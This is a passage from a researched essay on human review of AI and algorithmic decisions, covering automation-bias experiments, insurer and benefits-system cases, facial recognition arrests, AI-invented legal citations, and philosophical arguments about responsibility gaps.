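Earlier work on medical images found larger effects. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than in real screening, and no patient's health depended on the answers.

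Experience was more protective in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers looking for bulging arteries in the brain. Of the scans on which the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Together with the mammography result, this suggests that expertise helps, sometimes a great deal, but that an organisation cannot count on it.

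Reviewers can also fail by ignoring good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether access to GPT-4 improved physicians' diagnoses. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% for physicians with the model, 74% for those without it, and 92% for the model alone. Physicians had access to better answers than their own and gained almost nothing from them. The trial did not establish why, but some may have written poor prompts, and others may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Models have improved a great deal since then, so unnecessary disagreement with them now does more harm.

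Reviewers may miss some errors for reasons that have little to do with machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and did about equally badly with both. If so, replacing the tool with a respected colleague would not remove the problem, though a colleague, unlike an AI tool, cannot advise on thousands of cases a day.

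### People who supervise AI agents

Checking an agent's work is harder in one respect than checking a diagnosis, because the reviewer must judge work they did not watch. Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The instructions warned participants that those checks covered only basic functions.

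Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In the invented example above, a reviewer with that catch rate would barely break even. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. That doesn't prove that more time would have helped those who missed it, because finding a defect also creates work.

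Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched twelve employees of a large technology company supervise an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer that the participant had not corrected. In a later study by the same group, participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but they had judged the plan and missed a mistake in one of the steps.

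*What is Human in Judgment (2026)* reports low rates of deference to AI on an identification task. Participants came from the general public and from West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and gave their own answer before receiving advice. Members of the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of cases, and the West Point sample did so in 3.9%. The experiment could detect only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, so it does not show how often participants would have overlooked something the AI failed to mention.

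### When people and tools do better together

A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite it as a warning about badly designed review. The finding is a reason not to assume that a person improves on the tool. It isn't a reason to take the tools away, since a person with AI may still do better than a person without it. Working together tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better.

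*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses "synergy" only for cases where a person and a tool together outperform either one alone, and treats it as a more demanding goal than catching errors. Synergy does occur, and the best evidence for it comes from child protection, where workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a tool that sometimes showed hotline workers an incorrect risk score. Workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding the recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report*, the scores were wrong because the software miscalculated families' past contact with child services, and the workers could look up the correct history themselves. Reading that history was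 already part of their job.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, also measured what happened to the children. They randomly chose which of 4,681 referrals came with a risk score from 1 to 20. Teams of about five workers discussed each family and could ignore the score. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that, with the score already summarizing a family's history, they paid more attention to things the tool did not cover, such as recent changes at home.

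Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the tool outperformed the tool alone. That estimate comes from a simulation, because legal and practical constraints prevented them from letting the algorithm decide on its own for real families. The estimated effect on injuries is much firmer because it comes from the randomized comparison.

Courts offer a third case. When a person is sued over a debt and never responds, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and someone at the court must check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 such judgments in Los Angeles for *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) and found that 4% should never have been granted. The court's attorneys made these mistakes without AI, and they have about four minutes for each case, the same as the insurer's physician.

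Worledge and colleagues gave 66 law students ten minutes per case. Half the students had an AI assistant that quoted the relevant passages from the files. The assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster. They caught 17 of 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for too much, compared with 11 for the unassisted students. On six of the seven legal requirements, the assisted students scored higher than either the unassisted students or the assistant alone, but their lead over the assistant was only about one to three points and could be due to chance. On the seventh requirement, whether the amounts in two documents matched, they did slightly worse than the assistant alone.

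Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported mammography found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two people, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The trial compared AI-supported reading only with human reading, so it provides little evidence about how much the human readers added to the AI.

Much of the alarming evidence also comes from people with little reason to care. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who earn more by hurrying. The other four studies, which found no bias, all tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the few studies that did find automation bias under those conditions found much weaker effects. This is reason to doubt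 that the worst laboratory figures apply to working professionals. But the insurer's physician, who must finish fifteen cases an hour, is under pressure to hurry, as the online workers were.

The reviewers who succeeded had advantages that the insurer's physician lacks. The child protection workers routinely used information beyond the score. The law students could check a quotation faster than they could search a file of about 55 pages. The insurer's physician sees almost nothing except the tool's summary and would have to start again from the full file to check it properly.

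### Following the advice that fits

A reviewer's errors may also fall more heavily on some people than on others. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for officials following advice that matches their stereotypes and discounting advice that does not. A reviewer prejudiced against a group would then let the tool's mistakes stand when they hurt that group and correct them when they hurt others. The reviewer's overall catch rate could look acceptable even if it were close to zero for that group.

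They tested for selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the second, with 904 participants, people followed advice more readily when it agreed with group stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, did not replicate this result. The researchers suspect that a recent scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm had made officials more alert to discrimination. They found no evidence in any of the three experiments that people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert.

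A tool can also reduce the effect of prejudice. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, workers without the tool's scores investigated Black children far more often than other children with similar risks. With the tool, they investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children, with no detectable increase in harm. This finding is tentative because Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

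### Changing the review task

If anchoring is the problem, reviewers could record their own judgment before they see the tool's. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who first wrote down a provisional reading agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so both the catch rate and the false override rate in the break-even formula rose. Whether that reduces errors depends on the tool's accuracy, and with a very accurate tool it probably does not. The low switching rates at West Point are consistent with the idea that answering first protects people from bad advice, but the experiment cannot test this because every participant answered first.

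Warning reviewers about particular cases has better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors, as in the trial in Pakistan. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

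That is a worthwhile gain, but it came partly from three other language models, which did some of the checking. Their ratings set the lights that showed the physicians where to look. A green light on a wrong answer might make a physician less careful than no light at all.

Feedback may help too. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before they began the second three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. The study had no comparison group, so practice could explain some of the rise. The benefit of seeing the tool fail once seems to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an occasional reminder that the tool can fail would not keep the insurer's physician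 alert for a whole shift. The physician does not get even occasional reminders, because nobody reports back on which refusals were wrong.

A clearer display can make reviewers overconfident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Tools that supply direct answers carry a similar risk over time. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, by the social psychologist Spatola (2026), reports experiments in which people came to rely on such tools and then missed even obvious errors.

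Worledge and colleagues built their assistant around quotations for this reason. They cite research in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations, while verifiable evidence made them rely less on them. Their own experiment compared the whole assistant with no assistant, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the quotations. Quotations also help reviewers check only what the tool includes. If every sentence in the insurer's summary had linked to a page of the patient's file, the physician could have checked them all in four minutes, found them accurate, and still not known about the therapist's note.

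## Who answered for the harm in real cases?

American court records and news investigations give some idea of who bears the consequences when a reviewer misses an error. Experiments can measure how often reviewers miss errors, but not who answers for them. In unemployment benefits, health insurance and policing, the people who signed the decisions have seldom borne the known consequences, whereas lawyers who signed court papers that cited invented cases usually have.

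### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan began using MIDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in 2013. According to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, the software searched employers' and claimants' records and flagged people for possible fraud. It then sent them questionnaires through a mailbox on the benefits website, which many had no reason to check. Recipients had ten days to respond before a letter told them they had been charged with fraud. After a 30-day appeal period, the state started taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

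In most cases, no official did anything. Bridge Michigan reports in *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) that the state later acknowledged failing to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions. The state made matters worse by imposing large fines automatically. Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* point to a fault in importing data as part of the cause, so the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

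MIDAS flagged 53,633 cases between October 2013 and August 2015. The unemployment agency, working with the US Department of Labor, re-examined 22,427 of them and decided that 20,965 were not fraud, an error rate of 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017). Crootof and colleagues compare this with a 44% error rate for accusations that a person had reviewed, but the difference between the two rates is not necessarily the effect of review.

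The lower share of wrong accusations in the cases Michigan's staff handled probably reflects a different mix of cases more than the staff's skill at catching errors. If the two groups of cases had started out alike, with 93 innocent people among every 100 flagged, staff would have had to clear about 94% of the innocent people and none of the guilty ones to bring the share of wrong accusations down to 44%. By comparison, the programmers who supervised coding agents fixed 39% of the silent defects, though Michigan's staff may have been better at their task.

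Nobody assigned the cases to people or software at random, and "human review" could mean anything from a phone call to a quick look. The timing may differ too, since FOX 17 (2016) reports that the agency said employees would start double-checking MIDAS's findings in the fall of 2015, just after the period that the 93% covers. Both figures count only accusations, so neither measures how much real fraud the staff or the software missed.

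The main class action began in 2015 and took more than eight years. A 2019 decision by the Michigan Supreme Court reduced the number of people who could claim (State of Michigan, 2022). In 2022 the same court allowed the remaining claimants to seek money from the state for violating their right to due process. That October the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024.

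People who qualified for the settlement received refunds of more than 100% of what the agency had falsely said they owed, according to the University of Michigan (2024). But only about 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people the state had wrongly accused shared in the settlement. The agency had separately refunded others after reversing its findings.

The $20 million came from the Legislature, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), so taxpayers provided it, including the people MIDAS had accused. Neither the officials who let the system run unattended nor the companies that built it contributed. In the announcement by the Michigan Department of Attorney General (2024), the UIA's director said that the lawsuit had "pointed out the limitations of our existing computer system". That is true, but running it without supervision was the officials' decision.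 By then the state had awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace the system, Bridge Michigan reports.

MIDAS therefore produced no moral crumple zone. The fully automated cases had no reviewer to blame, so the state itself had to answer for the harm. It did so slowly and only for a minority of the people harmed.

### Cigna's batches of refusals

At Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, a medical director signs the refusals of claims flagged by software. ProPublica described the system, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), from internal documents and interviews with former staff. Cigna keeps a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for each illness, and the software flags a claim for refusal when a doctor bills for a test that does not match the patient's diagnosis.

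The documents show that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director refused 121,000, which would have taken about forty hours at that speed. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit", and said fifty claims took ten seconds. Former employees said the doctors did not see patient records.

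A conventional refusal could cost an insurer a few hundred dollars in staff time, so paying a small claim was often cheaper. Once a doctor could refuse hundreds of claims at a time, refusing became cheaper. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. Its officials estimated that the company would then refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million, and they added the test. Cigna also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

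Nick van Terheyden, a physician, was one of the patients who appealed. Cigna had refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer overruled both doctors, and Cigna paid the bill. ProPublica's account doesn't mention any consequence for the doctors who signed the refusals.

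Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that its doctors did not reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they deny payment rather than care. That last point is fair, and it makes these refusals less dangerous than the one in the stroke case. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions about the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. The problem with the signature is the same even though PxDx, as former staff describe it, is closer to a lookup table than to modern AI.

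The lawsuit, filed in California in 2023, has produced one significant ruling. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that Cigna had not used PxDx on the insurance claims of three plaintiffs, including the woman the case is named after. Cigna had submitted a sworn statement that patients whose claims are denied through PxDx receive a particular letter, and these three had no such letter. They therefore could not continue with their legal claims about the use of PxDx.

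The judge let other claims about PxDx continue. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and the judge rejected the idea that a director who merely "pushes the button" satisfies that promise, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The judge was interpreting the plan at an early stage of the case and made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did.

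When the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The parties proposed that the plaintiffs request class status by October 29 and that the last papers on the request be due in March 2027. The court's schedule put the trial in November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut. More than three years after ProPublica's report, no court has decided whether 1.2 seconds was enough time to review a claim.

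### UnitedHealth and the length of a stay

The case against UnitedHealth resembles the invented stroke case much more closely. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. (Wendell Potter is a former Cigna executive who became a critic of the industry.)

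The tool is nH Predict, from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how long the patient will need to stay. Lokken's estate and other patients allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates instead of physicians' judgment, and that employees who departed from the estimates risked being fired. Potter cites reporting on internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length.

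The claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" also comes from the lawsuit. That figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and the complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Like the appeal figures for Medicare Advantage plans in general, it does not show how many of the refusals that were not appealed were wrong.

UnitedHealth has consistently said that it does not use nH Predict to refuse care. In 2023 a spokesman said the company used the tool not to decide coverage but as "a guide" to the help a patient might need, the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) reports. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that about 2,000 care coordinators, licensed health professionals such as nurses or physical therapists, may approve care but may not refuse it. When they cannot establish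 that care is necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians. According to the company, only these physicians refuse care, and they do so after individual review, without relying on nH Predict.

Even if all of that is true, the tool could still affect who loses care. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they will review a patient's need to stay, but that they make the final decision on the schedule. A patient with a short prediction may therefore be reviewed sooner. If the coordinator is under pressure to match the prediction, they may also be more likely to send the case to a physician as a proposed refusal. The physician could then judge every file honestly without seeing the prediction that led to the referral. No court has found that this happened, but the possibility means that a physician's final decision may not rule out the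 tool's influence.

No court has yet examined the facts in full. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law displaces most state law on these plans. It allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. UnitedHealth had told members in its insurance documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions, and the court could compare that promise with what the company did.

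The court also excused the patients from finishing Medicare's four levels of appeal. The patients allege that UnitedHealth promptly issued another refusal whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that got close to the end of the appeals process. If so, hardly any refusal could reach a judge. At this stage the court had to assume that the allegations were true, so its decision does not show that they are.

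In March 2026, the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict's goals and design, the evaluation of care coordinators, and the work of the company's internal AI review board, but not the source code. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that the company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the contractor naviHealth and the nH Predict software. Because the contractor and the software changed at the same time, either or both could have caused the increase.

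By August, the patients were arguing in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members had overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review they had been promised. UnitedHealth wanted to add a defence that limits the ability to challenge prices filed with a regulator. The parties had not yet argued over whether the case could proceed as a class action. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

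Both lawsuits target the companies, not the physicians who signed the refusals. They have survived largely because each company promised its members a human decision. The promise therefore has some force, but relying on it narrows what a court will ask. If UnitedHealth proves that a physician really made each refusal, it may defeat the contract claim without showing that the refusals were right. The patients' main measure of damages is the value of the missing review, although they ask in the alternative for compensation for the breach itself. So far, patients and their families have borne the known costs.

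### Arrests after a facial recognition match

Police forces use facial recognition software to compare an image from a crime scene with a large collection of photographs. The software returns the most similar faces, which officers are supposed to treat as leads to investigate. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for a 2018 theft of watches from a shop, which he had not committed. The state police had run a blurry image from the shop's camera through their software, which returned an old driver's licence photograph of him.

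The match sheet warned that the match was a lead and not grounds for arrest. A detective needed more evidence, and got it by showing six photographs, including the one of Williams, to a security contractor for the shop. She had watched the same video but had not seen the theft itself, and she picked Williams. A prosecutor and a magistrate approved the warrant. Police held Williams for about 30 hours, and during questioning an officer conceded that the computer must have got it wrong.

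The confirmation was nearly worthless because it was not independent of the software's match. The software had searched a huge collection of photos for someone who looked like the man in the video, and the contractor then had to say which of six people looked most like him. If the software picks an innocent lookalike, a witness will probably pick him too, and the police will then have two pieces of evidence that rest on the same resemblance. Checking where Williams was on the day of the theft would have been a much better test.

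Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 for $300,000. The city also agreed to bar its police from arresting anyone based only on a facial recognition match or a lineup that merely follows from one, to require independent evidence, and to audit earlier cases going back to 2017. The city paid the settlement, with no contribution from the detective, the software's maker, or the prosecutor and magistrate who had approved the warrant.

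Other police forces have continued to make the same mistake. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who is not related to Robert, on an accusation of exposing himself to a woman in Manhattan. She had described a man about eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter than Williams. Facial recognition had produced his photograph, and she picked it from a set of photographs. He spent more than two days in jail. Prosecutors dropped the case in July after his lawyers used phone records to show he was elsewhere.

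In the same month, marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, for bank fraud committed in Fargo, North Dakota, more than a thousand miles away. Software had matched her to surveillance images, and a detective had compared them with photographs of her and decided they showed the same woman. She spent more than five months in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer obtained bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

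A Washington Post investigation published in January 2025 suggests that these were not isolated cases. Reporters examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people whom software had identified, even though no independent evidence linked them to the crime.

The known cases can't show how often the duty to confirm prevents a wrongful arrest, because when an officer checks an alibi and discards a match, no one sues and no newspaper hears about it. Only a dozen or so wrongful arrests of this kind are publicly known, out of a very large number of searches. In those cases, though, the duty gave officers something to write in the warrant application and required almost nothing of them. Detroit's new rule is better because it specifies what kind of evidence counts.

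### Invented cases in court papers

Lawyers, by contrast, have often answered for an AI tool's errors themselves. Language models sometimes cite court decisions that do not exist. In 2023 a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's claim against the airline Avianca, and his court filing cited several decisions that ChatGPT had invented. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without checking them. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases and told the judge. The judge fined the two men and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to the real judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He particularly criticized them for standing by the opinions after he had asked questions.

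Under federal Rule 11, a lawyer's signature on a filing certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law, no matter who or what wrote the draft. In a 2025 Wyoming suit against Walmart, one lawyer used his firm's AI tool to add cases to a filing, and eight of the nine cases in it were fake. The judge fined him $3,000 and also fined $1,000 each to two colleagues who had allowed their signatures on the filing without reading it.

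In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state's disciplinary authorities. One, a partner at a large firm, had inserted invented citations from ChatGPT into two filings, and the other two had failed to check them. The judge did not penalise the firm.

The signer sometimes shares the penalty with others or pays nothing. In a California case the same year, a court-appointed official ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 over a brief that cited invented authorities, but he declined to punish the individual lawyers. He said the brief had almost persuaded him. The companies that built the AI tools paid nothing in any of these cases.

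Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew a decision in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out invented quotations and misdescribed rulings. The same month, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order that had paused a state law on diversity programmes. The order had named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. Senator Charles Grassley demanded an explanation, and in letters made public in October, both judges blamed the errors on drafts issued before the usual review. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both judges accepted responsibility and described new checks. No consequences for either judge are publicly known beyond embarrassment and more paperwork.

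### Is it because citations are easy to check?

Lawyers may have been treated as they were because looking up a citation takes a minute or two and is clearly their job. Crootof and colleagues require that a reviewer have time, information, skill and authority before they can fairly answer for a result, and a lawyer who signs a filing has all four. Cigna's medical directors, at 1.2 seconds a claim, did not have enough time.

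The other cases put that explanation under some strain.

| Who signed | What a check required | Source of the duty | Who could readily penalise the signer | Known result for the signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer citing a case | A search in a legal database | Rule 11 | The judge in the same case | Fines, removal, referral for discipline |
| Judge issuing an order | The same search | The office itself | Nobody in the same case | A public letter |
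| Officer relying on a match | Comparing heights, or checking an alibi | The warning on the match, or police policy | The department | Usually none made public |
| Medical director refusing a claim | Opening the patient's file | The plan's terms and some state laws | The employer, which tracked speed | None made public |

The most telling comparison is between judges and lawyers. Lawyers paid fines for the same kind of error that judges only wrote letters about, although the error was equally easy for both to check. A judge's duty to read an order before issuing it is also at least as clear as a lawyer's duty to read a filing before submitting it. Checking was easy for the New York police too, since they could have noticed without a database that a suspect was eight inches too tall to match the description.

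It is fair to punish the signer when the work is easy to check and the duty is clear, but someone must also have a reason to look for the error and the power to act on it. In court, the opposing lawyer gains by exposing an invented case, and the judge can act within weeks. In Bovens's terms, the lawyer who cited the case faces a forum that can both question and penalise. A patient with a $350 bill is much less likely to find out how Cigna reached its decision, and a wrongly arrested suspect has to find a lawyer while in jail.

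Some errors are also easier to prove than others. A search can settle whether a cited case exists, but whether a stroke patient needs three more weeks of rehabilitation is a matter of judgment, so a physician who wrongly refuses it can usually offer some defence. This would explain why it is easier to punish lawyers for citing invented cases than for using weak arguments taken from an AI tool.

Holding the signer responsible has not stopped the errors. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has catalogued hundreds of court cases worldwide involving material invented by AI, most of them from after the Avianca fine made headlines. The Alabama judge chose a harsher penalty because she thought fines and embarrassment were clearly not working.

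## Is the reviewer morally responsible for a wrong decision?

A court can fine a lawyer for citing an invented case without settling any philosophical question, because the lawyer could easily have looked it up. It is harder to say whether the insurer's physician is morally responsible for signing a wrong refusal after reading a summary that left out the crucial note. Some philosophers hold that nobody is morally responsible for certain mistakes that machines make. If that is true of decision support tools, it is unjust to blame the physician or anyone else.

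### The argument for a responsibility gap

The argument comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, a paper about machines that learn. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between suitable alternatives in the light of them.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The operator can predict from the manual what the machine will do, and if the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible.
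3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. It is therefore unjust to hold either of them responsible for what it does.
5. Nobody else has enough control either, so nobody is responsible for some of the harm.

One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that learns a building's traffic by trial and error, so it must make some errors. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can say that the system had adjusted itself since installation. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

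The third step is weaker than it looks. Matthias knew that manufacturers can predict how often their machines go wrong, but he replied that a statistic doesn't guarantee against errors, so we can't use one to decide who is responsible. But if a company sold brakes knowing that 3% of them would fail, nobody would excuse it because it couldn't predict which cars would crash. The developer of the insurer's tool is in a similar position, since it knew about the missing notes but not about this patient.

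Matthias also accepts that nobody is responsible for some ordinary accidents. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, society bears the loss. He claims that learning machines will cause much more harm for which nobody is responsible.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that the programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyers that this might happen, or if the aircraft makes its own choices. The commanding officer is not responsible because the officer did not control those choices. The aircraft cannot be responsible either, because punishing it would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow believes a just war requires someone who can answer for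 each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

His point about warnings applies to the insurer too. Disclosing a flaw, unlike keeping quiet about it, passes at least some of the responsibility from the developer to a buyer who uses the tool anyway.

### When the tool only recommends

Both arguments concern machines that act by themselves. *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) gives another example, a car factory whose robots redesign the car when they find a part missing. The worker who pressed the start button could not foresee the redesign and cannot stop it, so Calderonio thinks it may be too much to hold that worker fully responsible for the result. A reviewer, by contrast, acts after the machine has finished. The insurer's physician sees the recommendation before it takes effect and can reject it.

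In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images, Matthias considered having an expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He dismissed the idea because the software was meant for places without such experts, and because nobody would need the machines if each one could have an expert to control it.

Insurers have shown that he was wrong about that, since a physician can process more requests with a tool than without one. But he was right that checking undermines the point of automation. If it is fair to blame the physician only when they have read the whole file, the tool saves much less time. It may still save some, as it did for the law students whose AI assistant quoted the relevant passages.

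Sparrow took human approval more seriously. He accepted that requiring a person to approve every lethal attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expected armies to drop the requirement once people became too slow. He also thought a version of the problem would remain even while a person made the final decision. For example, a fighter pilot may have to rely on software that marks other aircraft as friend or foe. Sparrow asked whether the pilot is still responsible for shooting if the marking is wrong. The physician with a one-page summary is in much the same position, but has minutes to decide instead of seconds.

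### A definition on which the reviewer always qualifies

The obvious answer to Sparrow's question is that the pilot could have held fire, just as the physician could have refused to sign. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, turn this thought into a formal definition. In their model, several agents act one after another, and each knows what the earlier ones chose. Agent *i* is responsible for a bad outcome if

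¬γ ∧ ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ

Here γ is a rule that ought to hold, such as "the insurer does not refuse care the patient is entitled to". The first part of the formula means the rule was broken. The rest means that agent *i* had some choice, vᵢ, that would have ensured the rule was followed whatever the later agents did.

Suppose a patient is entitled to care, the tool recommends approving or refusing it, and the physician has the final say. The rule entitling the patient to care is broken exactly when the physician refuses it. The physician could always have approved it, so the physician is responsible every time the rule is broken. The developer and whoever installed the tool are never responsible, because the physician might have refused the care no matter what the tool recommended.

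The result changes a little if the tool approves requests by itself and sends only proposed refusals to the physician. The rule is then broken only when t = 1 and r = 1. Either the tool or the physician could have prevented the harm alone, so the physician is still responsible every time, along with the tool. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility and regard it as a defect, since blame can be shifted from one to the other.

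This depends on the physician having a real veto. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, the governor can't grant it, and the board can say that the governor might have refused anyway. By the definition, neither is responsible for the execution, even if the prisoner was innocent. Some workplaces have a similar arrangement. If the physician could overturn the tool only with a supervisor's consent, and never bothered to ask, neither would be responsible by the definition either.

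An organisation can therefore make sure that somebody always meets the definition by giving the last person in the chain a veto. Lawmakers do more or less this when they require human review. If the definition captured moral responsibility, the veto alone would guarantee that someone was responsible for the outcome, however badly the review worked, which is a good reason to doubt the definition.

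### Knowledge and the cost of refusing

The definition goes further than the principle behind it. Jiang and Naumov take that principle from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who stated it in order to attack it. Under the principle, a person is morally responsible for what they have done "only if" they could have done otherwise. This makes the ability to do otherwise necessary for responsibility, whereas the definition treats the ability to prevent a bad outcome as sufficient.

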